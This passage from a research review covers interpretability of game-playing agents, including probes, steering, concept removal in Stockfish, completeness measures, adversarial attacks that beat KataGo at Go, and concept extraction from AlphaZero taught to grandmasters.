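This is strong evidence that the activations the probes found affect the agent's behaviour, especially because the agent was pushed towards a worse solution, which a general improvement in its play couldn't explain. But the random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation over five sets was between 33 and 38 points. Some of the vectors evidently diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path deters it. The box's route in the third layer is the cleanest result, at 80.6% against 4.1%.

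It is less clear that the edit changes a plan. An edit that means "never step here" might affect the network like a wall. Bush and colleagues show examples where the rest of the decoded plan also switches to the long route, but a phantom wall would cause that too. Better support comes from the agent's training. They made each version of the agent saved during training stand still for the first five moves of a level, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation. Versions whose probes scored higher also solved more additional levels with this extra time. In the trained agent, the decoded plans became more accurate during the pause.

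In chess, Sandmann and colleagues used a different kind of edit on Leela Chess Zero's policy network. They found that its middle layers often favour the winning move in a puzzle, but the final layers replace it. Of these "forgotten" puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. They suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, so they measured how much each layer's moves would change a Stockfish score on average, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. For example, if a quiet move improves the king's safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30, a layer that gives each move 50% has an average change of −5, and a layer that gives the quiet move 80% and the sacrifice 20% has an average change of +10. By this measure, the late layers did shift towards safety.

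They then found the direction in the activations that would most increase the final policy's preference for each score, and pushed the activations along it or against it. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, at the second-to-last layer. Its success rate on 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. On a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same edit recovered 71.7%. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

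Safety evidently influences the network's moves, but the edit may do more than undo the late layers' caution. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so any push towards riskier play would help. The experiment doesn't show that the network has an internal concept of safety, because the direction came from the policy's output and not from a probe. It does show that value regression isn't enough, since a test of the value output alone would not have revealed the policy's excessive caution. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the policy's move.

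Jiao and colleagues tried two interventions on Maia-2. In the first, they retrained only the network's output layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Across the settings where the network had been choosing wrongly, the share of moves that failed to address the concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece undefended, fell from 93.7% to 4.1%. An output layer retrained on one concept usually did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, so it hadn't become a better player overall. However, this intervention resembles a probe for good moves. It shows that the low-rated activations contain what is needed to play well, but gives little evidence about what the original output layer does with them.

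In the second intervention, Jiao and colleagues changed Maia-2's activations without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned set, and strengthened the features most closely associated with a concept. The share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one point on average, so the concept was about as readable as before but had more influence on the move.

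Steering can also show that a concept has little influence on an agent's choices, even though probes can detect it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines language models playing games such as a simplified form of poker, in which the opponent's card is hidden. Probes could find the models' estimates of hidden facts such as this card. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions had only a weak effect on the models' choices, and the effect was unreliable even when the push was towards the truth.

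A weak effect could also mean that the researcher intervened in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount, and a strong effect could be a side effect of the damage done by a particular type of intervention. *The Weight of Silence* therefore treats a single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six, of increasing severity, to the same hidden reasoning steps.

### Removing a concept from training

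None of these tests measures how much a concept matters to the agent. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated this for Stockfish 15.1 by training versions of its neural network with and without the concept. They trained a regular agent on the full data and, for each concept, a restricted agent from scratch on only the positions where the concept was absent. Each restricted agent then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. They took the difference in Elo as the concept's importance.

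| Positions removed | Restricted agent's score | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage: only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair: only one side has the pair | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair: only one side has the pair | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair: only one side has the pair | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite bishops: each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
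| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson included the last concept, whether exactly five of the pawns on the board stand on dark squares, as a control that should have no importance. Chess players care about which pawns share a colour with a bishop, but not about this count. The concept's drop of 1.8 is indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that discarding positions does little harm in itself. The control would be more convincing if it removed as many positions as the other concepts did, since an agent could also get weaker just from having less data. The largest cut removed just under 14% of the positions.

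The rest of the table roughly matches standard chess advice. Players value the bishop pair because the two bishops cover squares of both colours, and they don't think two knights cooperate nearly as well. The only mild surprise is that the pair of rooks did no better than the pair of knights, though their difference is too small to be significant.

Pálsson and Björnsson then checked whether probe scores measure importance. They probed the second layer of each network with a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. In the regular network, the probes were most accurate for the queen advantage and least accurate for the five dark-square pawns. They were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, but losing the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much. Someone judging by probe accuracy would have rated the two about equally important.

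They also correlated importance with three versions of the probe result: the accuracy on the regular network, the drop in accuracy when the concept was removed from training, and the gain over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Fall when the concept is removed | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
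| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Plain probe accuracy was only a moderate guide to how much a concept mattered, and subtracting the untrained network's accuracy didn't improve it. Comparing accuracy on the regular network with accuracy on one retrained without the concept worked best. For the queen advantage and the bishop pair, accuracy was noticeably lower on the retrained network. For the less important concepts it was nearly the same on both, presumably because a probe could work them out from the positions of the pieces. With the neural network probe, this comparison predicted a concept's Elo drop to within 3.7 points on average, against 8.8 for plain accuracy.

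These correlations come from only six concepts, so a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. All the correlations for plain accuracy fall below that and could be due to chance. The better method requires training a new network without the concept, and anyone who has done that can measure the Elo drop directly by having the two networks play each other. Its main use is therefore to show that the probe scores requiring less compute can't be used to measure a concept's importance.

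The most serious objection, which Pálsson and Björnsson raise themselves, is that removing a concept also removes whatever tends to occur with it. Positions in which only one side has a queen include nearly all those in which a queen faces two rooks or three smaller pieces. An agent that never trains on them misses the chance to learn to judge those matchups, as well as the value of an extra queen. The 31.6 points may therefore overstate the importance of the queen advantage alone.

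Removing positions from training can also remove too little of the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how each agent valued its pieces, and the one trained without queen advantages rated a queen only about half a pawn lower than the others did. It had evidently learned most of the queen's value from the remaining positions. The agent trained without knight-pair advantages even overrated the second knight. An Elo drop therefore measures how much playing strength an agent loses by never training on certain positions, which can be much less than it would lose by not having the concept at all.

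## What a prepared list of concepts leaves out

Even if a network encodes every concept on a researcher's list and each one affects the agent's moves, the list may omit most of what drives the agent's play.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A network evaluates chess positions using four quantities: material $m$, king safety $k$, mobility $s$, and a quantity $u$ that no player has a name for. They vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluation is

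$$e = 0.3m + 0.3k + 0.3s + 0.9u$$

The researcher's list contains $m$, $k$ and $s$. The network stores each in its own activation, so a linear probe predicts each with an $r^2$ of 1. Raising any of them by one standard deviation raises the evaluation by 0.3, so all three also pass an intervention test. But each contributes only $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the variance of the evaluation, while $u$, which is not on the list, contributes 0.81. The list therefore explains $0.27/1.08$, or 25%, of the variance. In two positions where $m$, $k$ and $s$ all equal 1, the three concepts contribute 0.9 to the evaluation. If $u$ is 1 in one position and −1 in the other, the network's evaluations are 1.8 and 0.

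A longer list doesn't necessarily explain more. Suppose the researcher adds the sum of material and king safety as a fourth concept. A probe would predict it perfectly, and raising it by one standard deviation would raise the evaluation by 0.42, the most of any concept on the list. The list would still explain 25%, because the sum adds no information beyond $m$ and $k$.

Real networks may not be so different: Stockfish's thirteen hand-written scores explained less than half of the variation in its neural network's evaluation.

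### Shared, human-only and machine-only knowledge

Schut and colleagues describe the problem with two overlapping sets, $H$ for what humans know and $M$ for what a machine knows. $M \cap H$ is shared knowledge, $H - M$ is what only humans know, and $M - H$ is what only the machine knows. A probe needs a rule or labelled examples, and only someone who already has the concept can supply them. Testing human concepts can therefore confirm shared knowledge, and if a well-controlled probe fails, that can suggest the machine lacks the concept. Such tests cannot find anything in $M - H$.

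Studying an agent's games has the same problem. People who analysed AlphaZero's games noticed that it tended to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues point out that this still describes the machine in terms that players already had. They also divide superhuman knowledge into ideas people don't have and new ways of reasoning with ideas they do have. A list could therefore contain every concept needed to explain an agent and still leave out how the agent combines them.

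Evidence that AlphaZero has machine-only knowledge comes from comparing the network's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations on the same number from human games. The comparison uses the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At a layer of the policy output, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so more varied positions in AlphaZero's games don't explain the difference.

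This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A faint direction adds as much to the rank as a strong one, and the extra directions might reflect unfamiliar arrangements of pieces rather than new ideas. Both sets also went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows how AlphaZero responds to human games, not what human players know.

The best case for testing human concepts anyway appears in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Understanding a network in depth takes a lot of work, and nobody knew in advance whether AlphaZero's network had anything in common with human thinking about chess. McGrath and colleagues argue that if researchers found no correspondence with human concepts, further study would be unlikely to be fruitful, but if they found some, a deeper investigation might well uncover more. Their paper came out two years before the one that raises the objection,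 and five people worked on both, so the two positions are closer to stages of one research programme than to a dispute.

Human concepts are also the only ones for which researchers have known answers to check a method against. Schut and colleagues tested their method on labelled human concepts before using it to search for new ones.

Both arguments seem partly right. The main uncertainty is whether finding familiar concepts in a network predicts that people will be able to understand the rest of it. In the invented example, finding $m$, $k$ and $s$ is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that anyone will be able to understand $u$.

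The boundary between shared and machine-only knowledge also changes over time. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, players long thought that a reply called the Berlin defence was slightly worse for Black than the usual pawn move. Kramnik then championed it at the highest level, and it became popular. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two favoured the pawn move almost as strongly. If someone had trained the first two before players changed their minds, their preference for the Berlin defence would have looked like knowledge that people lacked.

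### A concept that Go programs lacked

Superhuman Go programs turned out to lack something important that amateurs learn easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this gap without testing any concepts, by training an opponent to beat KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and had learned by a version of AlphaZero's method.

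The opponent, or attacker, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the group.

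KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Even when the unpatched version used ten million visits per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

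The attacker loses to amateur Go players. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

Testing known concepts would probably not have revealed this weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness. ELF OpenGo has it too, even though Tomlin's probes detected walls, eyes, cuts and ladders in that network almost perfectly. A rule to detect a closed loop of stones would have been easy to write, but nobody had a reason to include that concept in a list.

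Once researchers knew about the attack, they could find traces of it in the network. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the loop or broke it. A few groups of activations at layer 26 differed clearly between these positions, but the researchers found nothing comparable in earlier layers.

Later defences made the attack harder but did not stop it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move, but it became effective again after more training against the new networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and two networks of their own. In each row below, the attacker had trained further to beat that kind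 of defence.

| Network attacked | Defence | KataGo-style search, visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training games start from cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng's hardened network | Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 65,536 | 42% |
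| Tseng's vision transformer | A different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't show a clear trend because the attackers had different amounts of training. More search also helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, which describes the same research, reports that the attacker won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another attacker beat that network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a completely different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

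The last row is evidence about the cause of the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that networks of the usual design, in which each layer combines information from nearby points, learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. But a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction, also lost. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may rarely have to defend a large loop.

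They conclude that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. The differences at layer 26 suggest a milder failure, in which the network detects the loop but misjudges whether it is safe. In either case, a network that has learned to handle one attack can still lose to the next, even though the two look almost identical to people. Adding "cyclic group" to a list of concepts would therefore not solve the problem, because a probe trained on one style of loop might fail on another.

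Training an opponent takes a lot of computing power. Wang's cyclic attacker used about 14% as much as KataGo's own training. This method also finds only weaknesses that lose games, so it can't explain what an agent does well. The Hex agent's habit of filling dead cells rarely loses it a game, so an attacker would be unlikely to learn to exploit it.

### Measuring coverage

To find out how much a list leaves out, researchers can measure how well all its concepts together predict the agent's output. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2020, called completeness. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define the error of a set of concepts as

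$$\text{MCE} = \inf_{\eta}\ \text{RMSE}(f,\ \eta \circ C)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $C$ gives the concept values for an input, and $\eta$ is any function that predicts the output from those values. RMSE is the root mean squared error, and $\inf$ means the lowest error that any choice of $\eta$ can reach. The measure is therefore the error of the best possible prediction from the concept values alone. In the invented example, this error is 0.9, compared with 1.04 for always guessing the average.

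Allowing $\eta$ to be any function, rather than only a weighted sum, can change how much the concepts explain. Suppose that $u$ is the product of material and king safety, $m \times k$, instead of an unknown quantity, and that $m$ and $k$ are normally distributed. The best weighted sum of the three concepts still explains only 25% of the variance, but an $\eta$ that can multiply predicts the evaluation perfectly. The weighted sum falls short because it is too simple, even though the list of concepts is complete. The result for Stockfish's thirteen scores also came from a weighted sum, so a more flexible formula might have explained more.

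Nobody can try every function, so in practice researchers would train a flexible model to play the part of $\eta$. Its error on new positions estimates an upper limit on the true error. For concepts that come with a way to rebuild the network's activations, Kůr and colleagues prove another limit:

$$\text{MCE} \leq L \times \text{RE}$$

RE is the typical error of the rebuilt activations, and $L$ is the most the output can change per unit change in the activations. If $L$ is 2 and RE is 0.05, the completeness error is at most 0.1. Testing a list of human concepts usually doesn't involve rebuilding the activations, so this limit is more useful for methods that extract concepts from the network.

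A high coverage score can mislead in several ways, most obviously when the list is detailed enough to cover everything. For example, the list could consist of the 768 yes-or-no facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which together describe the whole board, and $\eta$ could be a copy of the agent's own network. Coverage would be almost perfect, but the list would explain almost nothing. A coverage score is therefore informative only alongside the length of the list and the complexity of $\eta$.

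Averaging can hide rare failures. Suppose a list's predictions of an agent's value output are off by 0.05 in 9,999 positions and by 2, the full width of the scale, in one. The root mean squared error rises only from 0.050 to 0.054. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for a chosen distribution of inputs. If the positions come from ordinary games, the score is weak evidence of how well the list predicts the agent in Go positions with large loops. Even a list that predicted KataGo's value output perfectly in those positions would not expose the weakness, because it would predict the same mistaken 99%.

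Finally, coverage can look too high if researchers use a probe's predictions in place of the true concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a set of concepts and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. During training, such models often learn to encode extra information in the concept values. For example, a model might predict 0.91 for "concept present" when the answer is yes and 0.97 when it is no. Both values count as "present", but the difference between them reveals the answer.

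Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts as one of the main reasons that concept predictions carry extra information, and that information can then hide the gap in the list. This is less likely with a probe on a frozen network, because the network isn't trained along with the probe. But the probe's predictions may still vary with other things in the activations, so it is safer to compute the concepts directly from the board.

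### Positions that the concepts can't tell apart

If an agent treats two positions differently even though every concept on the list has the same value in both, it must be using something that isn't on the list. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses a similar idea to choose concepts for an agent that will make decisions from those concepts alone. A concept is decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would be unable to distinguish situations that call for different actions.

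One example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay or move to either neighbour, and it earns a reward of 1 per step in states 1 and 3. It is allowed to know only one concept. If the concept is "the number is even", the agent can move when it is true and stay when it is false, which earns an average total reward of 9.5, with later rewards counting for less. If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can't tell state 1 from states 2 and 4, so it has to take the same action in all three and earns 9.1.

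Raman and colleagues measure the damage by the largest difference between states with identical concept values:

$$\epsilon = \max_{s,s':\ g(s)=g(s')}\ \max_a\ |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $g(s)$ is the list of concept values. They prove that an agent using only these concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total reward, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. This limit is loose, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an $\epsilon$ of only 0.01 it allows a loss of 2, while the total reward in the ring is about 10. Their algorithm chooses a limited number of concepts to keep confusable states as similar as possible. In their experiments it recovered hand-picked concept sets, and the resulting agents did as well or better.

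The algorithm is useful for shortening a list of concepts, but it can't lengthen one because it chooses from a fixed bank of candidates. To save computation, it merges all states that no candidate can tell apart, which are the states where a missing concept would show up. A researcher who wanted to explain an existing agent could instead collect pairs of these states and look for what separates them. With hundreds of concepts, few chess positions would match exactly, so the search would have to accept near matches.

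A similar method is to examine the positions where a list predicts the agent worst, which is how McGrath and colleagues noticed the role of capturable queens. It works best when the concepts already predict most positions well. If they explain only 25% of the variance, large errors are everywhere and the worst ones don't stand out. The method also depends on somebody recognising what the positions have in common. For an idea like $u$, a researcher might look at a hundred examples and see no pattern. The method also misses any mistake that the concepts and the agent share, because a shared mistake produces no prediction error.

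### Changing the examples

The positions used to test a concept can affect the result as much as the concept's definition. Schut and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions. One check is to repeat the test with another set, which for a chess agent could mean replacing human games with the agent's own. The rank results suggest that this would matter for AlphaZero, since activations from its own games spanned several hundred more directions at layer 19 than activations from human games.

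*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) studies AlphaZero-style agents for Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. It keeps all rotated and reflected versions of a position together, in either the training or the test data. A separate test set contains only shapes that don't appear in training, such as rows of four with a gap or threats in a corner. The study reports results on the two test sets separately, so a failure on new shapes is visible even if the average is good.

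The same study forces certain moves, such as blocking an opponent's row of four, and checks them against a list of correct moves. Separate code generates that list from the rules of the game, because the forced moves and the list would agree automatically if one program produced both. That code may accept correct moves that the intervention would not force.

Repeating a test on different examples can show that a result is fragile, but getting the same result on both sets doesn't prove that it is general. Two large collections of ordinary Go games would probably give the same result, and neither would contain many large loops. If the same rule labels both sets, any mistake in the rule will appear in both.

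### Predictions and judgements made in advance

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explanation may seem more understandable because it confirms what someone already believes, which can bias researchers' choice of explanations. A researcher who expects king safety to matter will probably report a result that confirms this, but may keep adjusting the method after a result that doesn't. Fixing the predictions in advance, including one for a control concept that ought to fail, makes it harder to favor expected results. It doesn't help with concepts that nobody has thought of, since nobody can make predictions about them.

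An expert can also judge an agent's play before seeing any measurements, as Kramnik did when he attributed AlphaZero's early gains first to material and then to king safety. He thought that the 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks, and that the 128,000-step version was much better than the 64,000-step one at judging which attacks would work. The later version would accept sacrificed material, defend, and win with the extra pieces. He saw less difference between the two versions in quieter play and in endgames.

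These judgements broadly agree with the measurements, which can't have influenced him. But his ideas and the Stockfish scores come from the same chess tradition, so their agreement can't show that the list of concepts is complete.

His impressions also gave the researchers a prediction to test, that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win material, before long-term positional play. He chose ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, and the saved versions of AlphaZero played 100 games from each.

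| Pairing | Elo gain, tactical openings | Elo gain, positional openings |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 steps | 365 | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps | 152 | 123 |

The gains were slightly larger in tactical openings, but by less than two points per 100 games in the first pairing and less than four in the second. If tactics came first, the later gains should have been larger in positional openings, but they weren't. These results are at most weak support for his idea.

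Judging games blind protects an expert from hindsight, but the expert's vocabulary is still limited. Kramnik described the games in terms of material, attacks and king safety, all of which were already on the list. If a version of AlphaZero is better for a reason that players have no word for, an expert may notice the improvement without being able to name it. Kramnik found that the 64,000-step version had a better grasp of king safety than the 32,000-step version and was also "somewhat stronger in all aspects".

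## Extracting concepts from the network itself

Researchers can also look for structure in a network's activations and decide afterwards what that structure means. Because nobody has to think of a concept before looking for it, these methods could in principle find something like the unnamed quantity $u$ in the invented example. People still make choices, but at other stages.

### Factors in AlphaZero's activations

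*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* includes an early attempt of this kind, alongside the probes. AlphaZero's layers keep the layout of the board, so the 16,384 activations in a layer form 64 lists of 256 numbers, one list per square. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) tries to rebuild all these lists from a small number of shared patterns, called factors. Suppose each list had only three numbers and the method had found the factors $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$. A square with a weight of 1 on the first factor and 2 on the second would have the activations

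$$1 \times (2, 0, 1) + 2 \times (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3)$$

To find the factors, a program stacks the lists from many positions into one large table $Z$ and solves

$$\min_{\Omega,\,F} \lVert Z - \Omega F \rVert^2 \quad \text{with no negative numbers in } \Omega \text{ or } F$$

$F$ contains the factors and $\Omega$ contains each square's weights. Since the weights can't be negative, one factor can't cancel another. This tends to produce factors that are either present or absent on a square, which makes them easier to interpret.

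Each factor has a weight for every square, so researchers can draw it as a shaded chessboard and look for what the shaded squares have in common. McGrath and colleagues recognised possible moves in some factors, and these factors develop over several layers, as the probe scores for threats did. NMF doesn't need a definition of a threat, so unlike the probe for Stockfish's threats score, it doesn't depend on how Stockfish values threats.

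However, someone still has to choose the layer and the number of factors. Too few factors can merge unrelated ideas, and too many can split a single idea. NMF also tends to find patterns that account for a lot of the activations, which may not be the patterns that affect the move most. The biggest limitation is that a person has to recognise the pattern in the shaded squares. Any chess player can spot a bishop's diagonal, but a factor that stood for an idea players don't have would probably look like noise.

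### Comparing chosen and rejected lines

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack, and to teach them to people. They looked for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of moves, because they assumed that a concept explains why AlphaZero chooses a plan.

The extraction started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The two versions differ by something AlphaZero learned late in training.

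For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a line of moves that it prefers and other lines that it considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for a concept vector $v$ that gives the preferred line a higher score than a rejected line at every depth $t$:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^-$ is the same for the rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most of them to zero. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They dropped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

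Taken literally, this problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum of weights. The working version must rule it out somehow, for example by requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher.

A small example shows how the method works and why it compares the preferred line with several rejected ones. Suppose a layer has three activations, and at some depth the preferred line gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and a rejected line gives $(2, 2, 2)$. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ scores them 3 and 2, so it is a solution because the preferred line scores higher. The vector $(0, 0, -1)$ scores them −1 and −2, so it is equally good. If a second rejected line gives $(2, 2, 0)$, the first vector still works because it scores that line 2, but the second vector fails because it scores the preferred line −1 and the new line 0.

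Even with several rejected lines, the inequalities are a weak test. Schut and colleagues branch off rejected lines at successive depths, stopping five moves before the end. If the lines are ten positions long, this gives five rejected lines and at most 50 inequalities, but the vector has 16,384 weights. A vector that satisfies them will almost always exist, even if no single idea lies behind AlphaZero's plan.

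They therefore looked for other positions, which they call prototypes of the concept, where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every depth. A meaningless vector would pass ten independent comparisons by chance in about one of every 1,000 positions. The real rate is probably higher because positions on the same line are similar. Given enough positions, even a meaningless vector will have some prototypes, so the filters that follow are important.

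### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", so they expect a real one to be teachable. Their test for each vector has four steps:

1. Collect the vector's prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a student that understands chess but not this concept. The student is the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
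3. Train the student to match the final version's policy on the training set.
4. Measure how often the student and the final version now choose the same move on the test set.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. Students trained on prototypes learned the test prototypes faster than the control students. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played them as well as versions of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

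This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing the student, which suggests that most vectors failed because weaker versions of AlphaZero already played the prototypes well or because no suitable student existed, rather than because a student failed to learn. Which concepts remained therefore depends heavily on the 20% limit.

Students trained on prototypes improved more than the control students, even on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, perhaps because each one teaches something about long plans. If so, the students' improvement doesn't show that the prototypes share a specific concept.

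The second filter tests whether a concept is new to people. It compares how well two sets of directions can rebuild the concept vector, one summarising the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and the other its activations on human games. Suppose the vector is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and each set has only one direction. If the human direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, the best reconstruction leaves an error of length 0.8. If AlphaZero's direction is $(0, 1, 0)$, the error is 0.6, so the vector is closer to AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it with less error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

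The novelty filter and the rank comparison both use AlphaZero's response to human games as a stand-in for what people know. Because of the rank comparison, Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than human games, and not in layers 20 and 21, where the ranks were equal or nearly equal. The novelty filter is probably also biased towards accepting concepts, because the vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games and so should fit directions from those games better, though it still rejected more than a quarter of them.

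### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four prototype puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

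| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, so the ordinary standard error must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. This is still reasonable evidence that the players improved, but it's much weaker than the reported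 standard error implies.

It is harder to say why the grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues describe no control group for them. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the same control would have worked for the grandmasters. Without it, we can't rule out that the players learned only that the answer to these puzzles is usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the scores, since each player had only about a dozen puzzles in each set.

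 In their summary, the researchers call the work a "preliminary human study" and a "proof of concept", which seems a fair description.

The players' comments suggest that the ideas were at least unfamiliar. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and some of the moves "something new" or "not natural". One said that a position was very complicated and that it was hard to know what to do.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance exposes the black king, although the detour seems only to help Black. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing after this trade. In another puzzle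 for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept after the lesson.

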